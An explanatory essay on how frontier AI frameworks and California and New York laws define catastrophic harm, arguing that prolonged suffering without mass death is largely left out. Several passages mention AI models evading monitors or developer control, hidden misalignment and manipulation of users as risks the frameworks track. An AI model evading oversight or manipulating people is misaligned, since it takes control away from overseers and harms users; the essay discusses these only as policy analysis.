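# Suffering in the measurement of catastrophic AI harm

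## What harm metrics count and what weighting suffering means

An outcome-based harm metric measures how bad an event is by its results, such as deaths, injuries, financial losses and lost years of healthy life. Insurers, health ministries and civil defence planners have long relied on such metrics. In recent years, lawmakers, researchers and the companies that build the most capable AI models have also used them to decide which potential harms from AI count as catastrophic.

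Harm metrics usually count deaths, serious injuries and financial losses. OpenAI keeps its strictest precautions for severe harm, which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A level of harm like this is a severity threshold. Suffering, meaning experience that is bad for the one who has it, counts under such a definition only when it accompanies death, injury or economic damage. Yet an AI system could in principle make a great many beings miserable for years while killing few of them and destroying little property. It matters whether current metrics would count this outcome, because much work depends on severity thresholds.

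### From a severity threshold to a test

Companies publish their severity thresholds in documents called frontier AI frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI issued early ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen developers have followed, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveys its members' practice.

Such a framework works backwards from the outcome. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes the sequence most clearly. Meta starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes that it wants to prevent. Its staff, sometimes with outside experts, then look for causal pathways by which an AI model could help to bring each outcome about. An account of such a pathway is called a threat model, which *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms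 by which AI might lead to catastrophe. For each pathway, Meta identifies the abilities a model would need and builds evaluations to test whether a given model has them. The level of ability that triggers extra safeguards is called a capability threshold.

OpenAI's tests for biological weapons follow from its decision to look for mass death. It counts thousands of deaths as severe harm, and people without expert training could cause that many by making a known pathogen into a weapon. OpenAI therefore sets its capability threshold at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions about troubleshooting failed lab procedures.

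Crossing a capability threshold can delay a model's development and increase the computing needed for training. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the higher of its two capability thresholds. The company paused work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) and made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing. OpenAI confirmed the judgement and the need for stronger safeguards in *Path to Astra*, published that September.

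If no severity threshold covers an outcome, nobody has a reason to write a threat model for it. Without a threat model, nobody lists the abilities that would make the outcome possible, so evaluators have nothing to test for and no result can trigger a safeguard. The gap tends to persist, because the evidence that might have alarmed someone would have come from the missing tests.

This sequence is not always followed. Analysts sometimes begin with a model's abilities and ask what harm might follow, as the Frontier Model Forum describes, and some developers study how people use released models to spot dangers they had not foreseen. But the Forum suggests judging a newly found risk by the same features as known ones, including "severity and scale", which it explains as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. An overlooked outcome found in these ways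 still has to meet the severity threshold, or at least someone's interpretation of "severe harm".

Testing for causes that many harms share offers more protection against overlooking suffering. For loss of control, where humans can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, Meta defines the outcomes as failures of control, such as losing the ability to monitor a system in operation. It does not list the possible harms because it considers many of them unforeseeable. A test of whether a model can evade its monitors is relevant to anything the model might do after evading them, including causing suffering that no metric counts.

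The links between harm definitions and capability thresholds may also be looser in practice than on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the companies' documents, gives OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm but finds no explicit link between that definition and the capability thresholds. If experts set those thresholds by judging what looks dangerous, adding suffering to the definition would change less than a direct link would suggest, unless the experts also started looking for different dangers.

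Listing a harm as a risk category also does not guarantee that it will be tested for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has no worked-out capability tiers for manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach to it exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may address the risk better than evaluation beforehand.

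Besides severity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires that a risk be plausible, measurable, "net new" (out of reach with existing tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable" to be fully tracked. The last condition fits suffering poorly, because much of what makes suffering bad is how long it lasts. Read literally, "irremediable" covers all past suffering, since it can't be undone. But Meta applies nearly the same condition, and among the examples of what may fall outside its framework are harms that might "unfold gradually or be partially remediable".

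Threat modelling can cover slow harms. Bales builds a threat model in which disinformation, surveillance, unemployment and other harms feed on one another, without any single triggering event, until the total is far worse than the sum of the parts. But Bales, too, starts by specifying the outcome, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and the rest of the analysis follows from that choice.

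### A general harm function

A formula makes it easier to see what a given metric counts:

H = a × deaths + b × money lost + c × Σ f(intensity) × duration

H is the total harm of an outcome, and the weights a, b and c set how much each kind of loss matters. Σ sums over everyone who suffers. For each of them, the function f turns the intensity of the suffering into a rate of harm, and the formula multiplies that rate by how long the suffering lasts. If the intensity changes over time, the harm from each period is calculated separately and added up. Only the ratios between the weights affect how outcomes rank, since doubling all three doubles every score.

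Company frameworks mostly join their levels with "or" rather than adding harms up this way, so an event qualifies if it reaches any one level. The levels still imply weights if we assume the companies thought the alternatives about equally bad. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets the line at more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of losses from a single incident, which makes one death equivalent to $20 million. The thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework imply a figure nearer $100 million. Probably no one at OpenAI meant either figure as the price of a life, but each is the ratio of a to b that the framework implies.

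The weight on suffering, c, is harder to find. If a definition counts only deaths and financial losses, c is zero, so two events with the same deaths and losses get the same score no matter how much the survivors suffer. The figures in the Frontier Governance Framework count only deaths and financial losses, although its broader phrase "severe harm" could include other harms.

Harm metrics more commonly include suffering in a category such as "serious injury" or, in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "grave injury". This amounts to a very crude choice of f, in which anyone whose condition falls short of the category adds nothing to the count and anyone who qualifies adds one, the same as a death. Duration makes no difference, so a month of agony and thirty years of it count the same if both qualify as grave injuries. The framework's definition does not specify whether a purely psychological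 injury can qualify.

The money term captures some suffering, because distressed people miss work and need treatment. But it measures the financial costs of suffering, not how bad the suffering is, so it barely counts the misery of someone with no job and no access to a doctor. The death term also overlaps with suffering, because people often suffer before they die and their families grieve afterwards. To avoid counting this suffering twice, *a* should stand for the loss of life alone.

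A suffering-weighted metric is one in which the amount and intensity of suffering directly change the score, so that c is above zero and f is more than a yes-or-no test. Health economists have used something close to one for decades, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Some proposals for AI thresholds move in the same direction. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends that thresholds account for decline in quality of life and threats to human rights, alongside deaths, property damage and financial loss. It does not recommend a standard severity scale, so its proposal adds a term to the formula without giving c a value.

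Whoever applies the formula must also decide whom to include in the sum. They may count only humans, or also animals, or conceivably AI systems. A metric can weight human suffering heavily and still give a hen's suffering no weight because the sum excludes hens.

### What it means to give suffering more weight

The claim that suffering deserves more weight can mean any of three things, and people often treat an argument for one as support for the others.

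The most modest claim is that suffering should count at all, apart from death. In the formula, c should be greater than zero. Hardly any moral theory denies this. Torture, for example, is a serious wrong even when the victim survives. The objections are practical, because distress is harder to measure than deaths are to count, and a threshold is of little use if people cannot agree whether something has crossed it. Raman and colleagues ask for thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. The Frontier Model Forum adds that governments everywhere broadly recognise the extreme risks in current frameworks, whereas culture may shape how people perceive other AI risks. These are good reasons to keep the measurement of suffering simple. They seem weaker as reasons to leave it out, because that sets c to zero, an estimate almost nobody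 would defend.

A more contested claim is that intense suffering should count for more than its proportional share, so that f curves upward. Suppose intensity runs from 0 to 10, and one person at level 9 is compared with people at level 3 for the same length of time. The number of people at level 3 needed to equal that one person is three if f is a straight line, nine if f squares the intensity, and 81 if f raises it to the fourth power. The most extreme version is lexical priority, the view that some harms outweigh any amount of lesser ones, so that no number of people at level 3 would be enough. If "9" already means "three times as bad as 3", a curved f exaggerates the difference. The claim therefore has content only when the numbers have an independent source, such as patients' ratings of their own pain, and the dispute is then partly about what those ratings mean.

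Then there is the claim that suffering outweighs an equal amount of happiness. It has no place in H, which contains no happiness. To express it one needs a measure of overall welfare, such as

W = happiness − k × suffering

where k = 1 treats the two alike and a larger k favours the relief of suffering. Suppose a life holds three units of happiness and two of suffering. With k = 1 its balance is plus one; with k = 2 it is minus one. The choice of k matters enormously when someone compares whole futures, for example human extinction with survival in a world that contains a great deal of misery. It matters much less to a company deciding whether a particular kind of disaster is bad enough to test for.

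"Asymmetric weighting" commonly refers to both an upward-curving f and a k above one, but a person can accept one without the other. For example, someone who thinks extreme agony is disproportionately bad and extreme joy disproportionately good would curve f on both sides but keep k at one. A classical utilitarian, who adds up pleasures and subtracts pains without giving extra weight to either, accepts neither kind of asymmetry but still holds that c is above zero.

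Conflating these claims leads to bad arguments on both sides. A standard objection to a large k is that it could make the painless disappearance of a mostly happy world look like an improvement. That objection may well succeed, but it is not a reason to leave ten years of misery out of a harm metric. Likewise, showing that a law or framework omits suffering does not show that suffering should take precedence over happiness. The complaint that AI harm metrics neglect suffering depends only on the weakest claim, that c should not be zero.

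### Four test outcomes

Metrics that use different units are hard to compare in the abstract, so this section applies each one to the same four hypothetical outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A | An attack kills 1,000 people | Within an hour |
| B | 100,000 people live in confinement and severe distress, with no deaths and no loss of property | Ten years |
| C | Ten million people have moderate depression | One year |
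| D | A billion farmed animals suffer because an automated system cuts costs | One year |

Outcome A is sudden, lethal and easy to verify. Outcome B involves no deaths or property loss, so all of its harm comes from the intensity and duration of the suffering. In outcome C, the suffering is milder than in B but affects a hundred times as many people. Outcome D has no human victims and requires no attacker or malfunction, because the system may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

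Outcome B contains one million person-years of suffering and outcome C ten million, so on the suffering term alone B is worse only if f gives a year of severe distress more than ten times the weight of a year of moderate depression. How D ranks depends on the range of the sum. None of the four outcomes involves happiness, so they provide no information about k. All four are also tiny compared with an s-risk, a risk of suffering far greater than all that has occurred on Earth so far.

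### Neglect and narrow scope

A metric neglects one of these outcomes if its designers never considered the outcome and none of their other rules covers it. A low score, or no score, is not enough to show neglect, because the designers may have considered the outcome and deliberately kept the metric narrow, leaving the outcome out for a reason and assigning it to another policy that deals with it.

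Developers do give reasons of this sort. The Frontier Model Forum explains that many developers already have broad risk policies, and that frontier frameworks add scrutiny for the few risks that ordinary risk management may not handle. OpenAI defends its high bar for severe harm as a way to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. When it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that persuasion did not meet the criteria and listed other ways it would address it, including its published rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The removal was clearly deliberate, though one can disagree with it. Meta is vaguer. It describes harms that unfold gradually as serious and assigns them to "other safety and integrity processes", but it does not name those processes in that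 passage, so an outsider would have trouble checking whether they cover any particular harm.

Raman and colleagues think the narrow scope is a mistake. They argue that concentrating on specialised, sometimes futuristic capabilities draws attention away from hazards that exist today and lets the industry avoid responsibility for slow damage such as large-scale discrimination. Their own draft of November 2024 defined intolerable misuse risks by capability alone. They widened it after a workshop and new policy proposals persuaded them that the most likely harm would come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical domains.

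A company or legislature may knowingly exclude an outcome and point to another policy that does not mention it, or that sets no level of harm at which anyone has to act. This is probably common, and it leaves the people or animals concerned no better protected than if the outcome had been overlooked. A stated reason for an exclusion therefore shows that it was deliberate, but whether the outcome is covered depends on what the other policy requires, and of whom.

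## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define catastrophic harm

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for preventing the worst harms their AI models could cause. OpenAI quantifies these harms, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe them in words. None of the three definitions mentions suffering, so whether it counts depends on how broadly one interprets phrases such as "grave injury" and "severe harm".

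### OpenAI's figures and the price of a death

OpenAI uses two definitions of catastrophic harm. Its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) still described that framework as the foundation of its approach when it announced the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The newer document uses California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which has a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

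The price of about $100 million per death implied by the Preparedness Framework is very rough. It assumes that "thousands" means 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. If the figures were $200 billion and 9,000 people, the price would fall to about $22 million. If they were $900 billion and 2,000 people, it would rise to $450 million. Because OpenAI counts a grave injury the same as a death, each of these is a price per death or grave injury.

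None of them is a true exchange rate, because an exchange rate would let one loss make up for a shortfall in the other. Take an attack that kills 1,500 people and does $150 billion of damage. At $100 million per death, it is as bad as 3,000 deaths and should easily clear a bar of 2,000. Under OpenAI's either/or rule it does not qualify, because it reaches neither level. If N is the level for deaths and M the level for money, a rule that added losses together would treat an event as severe when

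deaths/N + money/M ≥ 1

whereas OpenAI's rule requires that

max(deaths/N, money/M) ≥ 1

The two rules are certain to agree only when an event involves a single kind of loss. An either/or rule also does not rank events above the threshold, so 2,000 deaths and two million deaths count the same.

The ratio may be a by-product if a company sets each level at the point where that sort of disaster overwhelms ordinary precautions. This would explain the roughly fivefold difference between the values implied by OpenAI's two documents ($100 million and $20 million per life) better than a change in how the company values human life.

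An either/or rule also weakens the common objection that suffering can't be counted because nobody can convert it into dollars or deaths. OpenAI could add "or one million person-years of severe distress" to its definition without converting anything, though it would have to defend that number. Compared with 2,000 deaths, it implies 500 years of severe distress per death, which looks like a cautious starting point because an early death usually takes away a few decades of life.

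### Definitions without numbers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" only for the worst harms advanced AI might cause, such as threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it intends the plain meaning of the words and deals with legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

Anthropic comes closest to quantifying catastrophic harm when it describes novel chemical and biological weapons with the potential for consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. COVID-19 killed millions of people and left many more ill, bereaved or isolated. The word "consequences" is broad enough to include all of these harms, but Anthropic does not specify which it would compare, and it applies the comparison only to weapons.

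Elsewhere its examples concern humanity's survival and the stability of large systems. Under this definition, suffering would count if it came with a collapse of, say, the food trade or political order, but the same amount of suffering might not count if such systems kept working.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "severe" harm from merely "significant" harm. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added the "significant" tier and a glossary, but the glossary defines neither word. A model reaches the main capability threshold for weapons when it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so Google's staff must have some sense of how large different harms are to apply the threshold.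 The framework contains no scale for comparing them.

Because Google's framework leaves the word undefined, its evaluators could treat mass misery as severe harm without revising the framework. They could also ignore it indefinitely, and no outsider could show that they had broken their own rules.

### How Anthropic's Risk Report weighs outcomes

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its policy requires each report to set out the criteria for choosing threat models, the evidence on each threat and an overall assessment. The August 2026 *Risk Report* covers three threat models in 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that explains the report's argument.

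The longest part concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Anthropic makes eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. If a model were pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would mitigate catastrophic harm. It also treats reversible threats separately from irreversible ones.

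These claims grade likelihood in fine steps, such as "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but mostly treat severity as a single category, catastrophic harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic now rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Such a rating would be the same for a small chance of human extinction and an equally small chance of a long, brutal dictatorship, provided both count as catastrophic.

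Under the policy, Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and its February report includes a section on the benefits of operating as a frontier company. A threshold needs only a measure of harm, but this comparison weighs faster medical research and higher incomes against possible disasters, so it depends on the weight of suffering relative to happiness, k in the earlier formula for welfare. Someone who counts suffering double could accept every probability in the report and still reach a different conclusion. The policy prescribes no common unit for the comparison, so Anthropic's staff have to rely on judgement.

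### Where the threat models end

The three companies have settled on similar threat models, despite their different definitions.

| Threat model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Stated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Terror attacks, a pandemic-scale event, up to millions of deaths |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes | Large-scale attacks, including on military and industrial systems |
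| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weaker oversight, faster arrival of other threats, upsets in the balance of power |
| Misaligned or uncontrollable AI | Partly | Yes | Yes | Loss of human control, higher odds of a later catastrophe |
| Manipulation | Only in the legal framework | No | Yes, exploratory | Interference in elections and public debate, or "severe" harm not further described |

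None of these threat models has prolonged suffering without mass death as its stated outcome. However, several have no stated final outcome and could lead to such suffering.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to addressing suffering. It covers AI that could do the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development and robotics, and rapidly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic recommends that developers at this stage prevent even their own chief executives from getting around internal rules on how staff use the models. Presumably one reason to fear a sudden concentration of power is what its holders might do to everyone else, and a regime could keep people in misery for decades without killing many of them. But the threat model ends at the shift in power, so people using it don't have to consider what life would be like afterwards, or whether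 some outcomes would be much worse than others.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines loss of control to include any autonomous conduct by a model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Assault and extortion can cause great suffering without killing anyone. The list omits false imprisonment, which is the main wrong in outcome B, the ten-year confinement.

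Google's threshold for manipulation is a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to the point of causing severe harm. A model that made its users miserable without changing their beliefs or behavior would not reach this threshold, although manipulation might seem a natural category for psychological harm. Google tests for manipulation before release, whereas OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may work better. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, compared with 12 on weapons and seven on cyberattacks, so a harm that works through people's minds is evidently not too vague to evaluate.

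### The four test outcomes

Applying the definitions to the four test outcomes produces few clear answers.

| Outcome | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack kills 1,000 | Borderline | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |
| B: 100,000 in severe distress for ten years | Only if distress is a grave injury | Only if lost earnings count | Probably not | Unclear |
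| C: ten million with moderate depression | Very unlikely | Only through its costs, and if it is a single incident | Probably not | Unclear |
| D: a billion farmed animals suffer | No | No | No | Probably not |

Outcome A's 1,000 deaths are not "thousands", so the attack would meet the Preparedness Framework's definition only if it also gravely injured a thousand or more people, which is quite possible. Whether it met Anthropic's definition would depend on the aftermath. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and led to two wars, so a death toll far below that of COVID-19 can still disrupt global politics.

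Outcome B has 100,000 victims, many times the Preparedness Framework's threshold. It meets the framework's definition only if years of severe distress count as a "grave injury", and an ordinary reader might well think first of physical wounds.

B could also count as catastrophic because of financial losses, since the captives lose ten years of wages, though no property. The Frontier Governance Framework's threshold of $1 billion, spread over one million person-years, comes to $1,000 per person per year. If "losses" includes lost earnings and the whole confinement counts as one incident, captives in France would easily exceed that threshold, while captives in Burundi, where most people earn less than that, would not, even if they suffered just as much. The Preparedness Framework's threshold of $200 billion comes to $200,000 per person per year, which almost no group of captives would have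 earned.

For outcome C, the corresponding sums are $100 and $20,000 per person. If ten million people had moderate depression, their losses from treatment and missed work would probably reach $100 each. But an illness that develops gradually across a population is hard to describe as a single incident. Even in a rich country, losses would average $20,000 only if most of the ten million stopped working for months.

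Outcome D might count as a financial gain, because the automated system cuts its owner's costs. OpenAI's higher threshold refers to people, and neither Anthropic nor Google mentions animals when describing the harms it wants to prevent.

Even if OpenAI broadened its definition of harm to count severe distress as a grave injury, B would have to meet the company's other criteria for a fully tracked risk before OpenAI tested for it. Someone would have to describe a plausible way for frontier AI to bring B about, perhaps through systems that identify, follow and guard people with very few human staff, and evaluators would need tests for those abilities. B would probably meet the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, since OpenAI accepts harms that are "immediately felt" and captives suffer from the first day.

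The hardest criterion to meet is that the outcome be "net new". Governments could already confine 100,000 people without AI in 2021, OpenAI's example of a baseline year. But an outcome can also be new if AI makes it possible for a different actor or at a lower cost. A small armed group that held 100,000 people with automated guards would count. An established police state would count only if AI let it do something it could not do before, or do it at a lower cost. So OpenAI has a reason, unrelated to how it values suffering, to exclude some versions of B.

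OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons also shows that leaving out a risk does not necessarily mean taking it lightly. Nuclear and radiological weapons could kill thousands, but OpenAI does not fully track these risks in the Preparedness Framework and puts them in a lower group of "research categories". In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

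### The defence of deaths and dollars as proxies

Developers could reply that deaths and financial losses are good proxies for everything bad about a disaster. These measures are appealing partly because outsiders can check them. Two investigators will usually reach similar figures for how many people an attack killed, but they may never agree on how miserable the survivors are.

That is a strong argument for laws, which attach duties and penalties to events that have happened. It is weaker for company frameworks, because staff apply those definitions to disasters that have not occurred, where every death toll is an estimate. OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable, by which it means that evaluators can test for the abilities that would make the harm possible. They do not have to measure the harm itself. Anthropic and Google can hardly use the argument, since "fundamental destabilization"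 and "severe" are no easier to verify than severe distress. Some facts about suffering are also quite easy to count. In B, an inspector could count the captives and their years in captivity about as reliably as deaths, even if the intensity of their distress remained a matter of judgement.

A better argument is that mass death nearly always brings mass suffering, so a framework that prevents one prevents the other. The formula for harm shows when this works. Suppose every death in a disaster comes with about the same amount of suffering, s, among victims, survivors and families. The suffering term is then just s multiplied by the number of deaths, and total harm becomes

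H = (a + c × s) × deaths + b × money lost

In that case, ignoring suffering gives deaths too little weight relative to money, but it cannot change how disasters rank by death toll. A company that looked only at deaths would still identify the right disasters.

Pandemics fit this description fairly well. A pathogen that kills more people will generally also make more people ill, bereave more families and force more people into isolation. Precautions against the deaths, such as having a model refuse to help someone produce a pathogen, also prevent the illness and grief, so adding suffering to the biological threat models would change very little. Exceptions include a disease that seldom kills but disables millions of people for years. OpenAI's inclusion of grave injuries would cover such a disease, and Anthropic's comparison with the consequences of COVID-19 might.

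In B the proxy fails completely. There are no deaths for s to multiply, so the measure is zero however bad the confinement is. Such outcomes may be rare, or AI may be unlikely to cause them, but the companies' existing threat models are poor evidence for either claim. Where staff choose threat models by looking for mass death and economic damage, death and suffering will occur together in nearly all the models they choose. Finding out how often severe suffering occurs without death would take a search that started from severe suffering and worked backwards to the abilities an AI system would need to cause it. None of the three frameworks describes such a search.

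OpenAI argues for a high bar because attention is scarce. Anthropic takes 186 pages to cover three threat models, so a fourth would add considerable work and might leave staff less time for bioweapons risks. The companies also disagree about which familiar risks deserve the effort. OpenAI and Google track cyberattacks, but Anthropic leaves them out of its core threat models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds this odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but he thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

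However, scarce attention is a reason to set a high threshold, and it cannot justify one that no amount of suffering would reach. A company can set a high threshold for suffering as easily as for deaths. If a threshold of one million person-years of severe distress would include too many cases, the company could require ten million.

A more specific reason for the companies to treat slow harms differently is that people have years to notice and stop a harm that takes years to build up, but much less time to stop a pandemic or an attack on a power grid. Google cites the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation, and society's ability to defend itself, as reasons not to demand very costly security for manipulative models. In B, the confinement can last ten years only if everyone able to end it fails to do so for that whole time. Having so long to respond is reassuring for many slow harms.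 It is much less reassuring if the captor is a government with a firm hold on power or an AI system that nobody can shut down, and those are the cases in which B is most likely to last ten years.

All three companies say that their frontier frameworks are only part of what they do. Anthropic says it handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, scams and influence operations. Surveillance is especially relevant because anyone who wanted to confine 100,000 people would first have to find them. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes rules on child safety, sexual content and medical information, and OpenAI tests how its models respond to users in mental distress.

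OpenAI describes its wider safety work as covering many harms "below this severity". In general, frontier frameworks seem to cover the largest harms and other policies the smaller ones. Because OpenAI measures size in casualties and dollars, an enormous harm of another kind falls under the policies meant for lesser problems. Those policies have weaker tools. When Anthropic discovers misuse, it disrupts the activity, strengthens its safeguards and, where appropriate, shares its findings with the authorities, but only after someone has started using a model to do harm. Capability thresholds apply earlier. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has safeguards in place, and at the "Critical" level it requires them even during development. Google releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds only after an internal review accepts the remaining risk. Anthropic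 promises less because it no longer commits to meeting its own industry-wide recommendations if its competitors do not, but it must still publish an analysis of each of its threat models every few months.

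## Deaths, injuries and rights in California, New York and EU law

California now requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the worst risks those models pose. American lawmakers have mostly defined catastrophic harm by the number of casualties and the dollar value of damage. EU law instead lists what AI might damage, including public health and fundamental rights, and sets no minimum number of victims.

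### California's definition, clause by clause

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

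A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
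- evades the control of its developer or user

The statute could in principle cover suffering, because an incident can qualify without causing any deaths. Whether it does depends on the meaning of "serious injury", which the statute does not define. The best argument for including mental harm is the wording of other clauses. Developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or "serious physical injury", and some incidents count only if they cause "bodily injury". Courts often presume that legislators who use different words mean different things, so "serious injury" without "physical" should be broader. The statute also requires courts to interpret it liberally.

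But courts also interpret words by the words around them, and this phrase appears beside "death" in a definition about weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime. A severe psychiatric illness caused by an attack seems to have a fair chance of counting as a serious injury. Undiagnosed distress seems much less likely to count. Even if mental harm counts, developers would normally have 15 days to report it, because the 24-hour rule covers only death and physical injury.

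The single-incident limit excludes most harm that accumulates. If a model drives thousands of users into depression over many separate conversations, it is hard to identify a single incident. The list of conduct excludes more harm, because a model can make people miserable while its developer fully controls it and without committing any of the listed crimes.

The property clause covers little suffering either. Property can be intangible, but wages that a captive never earns are not obviously lost property, and the statute excludes falls in the value of shares. Outcome B, the ten-year confinement, was most likely to meet OpenAI's version of this threshold through lost earnings, which may not count under the law itself. Animals count only as property, so keeping a billion hens alive in worse conditions would not reach the threshold, although a disease that killed $1 billion worth of cattle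 would.

SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If a federal agency used automated guards to lawfully detain 100,000 people, the definition would not cover the detainees' distress, however intense.

The definition of catastrophic risk also limits whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who discovered that a model was likely to cause mass depression would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of the law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of the models and companies it covers, but it doesn't provide for a regular review of which harms count.

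### How 100 became 50

In early July 2025, the bill's casualty threshold was more than 100 people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, contains the amendment that cut it to 50. The committee's commentary discusses audits, reporting deadlines and capability thresholds at length but does not explain the new casualty figure.

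Halving the number made the law stricter, but other edits narrowed it, and those matter more for slow or non-fatal harm. In July the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September only the single incident remained. Ten years of confinement is easier to describe as a course of conduct than as a single incident.

The early July bill also covered any "serious or violent felony" that a model committed with limited human intervention. California's lists of these felonies include kidnapping and, because it carries a life sentence, torture. The final list of murder, assault, extortion and theft includes neither. If serious injury includes mental harm, the early July bill would have covered a version of outcome B in which an AI system seized and held the captives. The final law covers it only if the whole captivity can count as one incident and that incident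 involves conduct the law lists, such as an assault or an escape from human control.

By September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had listed more than a dozen ways in which legislators had scaled back the bill in response to its opponents. They had dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list covers most changes to the definitions in a single line about narrowing and refining them, so it is unclear whether anyone considered prolonged captivity when legislators removed the words that covered it.

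Legislators had used a more open definition in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covered mass casualties and at least $500 million of damage, as well as other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity, so it could include harms the bill did not name.

Other omissions look deliberate. The committee's September analysis describes chatbots that form intimate bonds with users through flattery, so its staff were aware of harms that involve no weapon. It also cites advice from Newsom's expert working group to focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. California does have a separate law for companion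 chatbots, SB 243.

### New York and the proposals in Congress

New York first passed a broader definition than California's, then adopted California's. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered critical harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares this threshold with SB 53's. That version of the Act also covered nearly any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including unlawful imprisonment, that a model might commit without meaningful human intervention.

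Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York therefore also lowered its casualty threshold and dropped the long list of crimes that would have included imprisonment.

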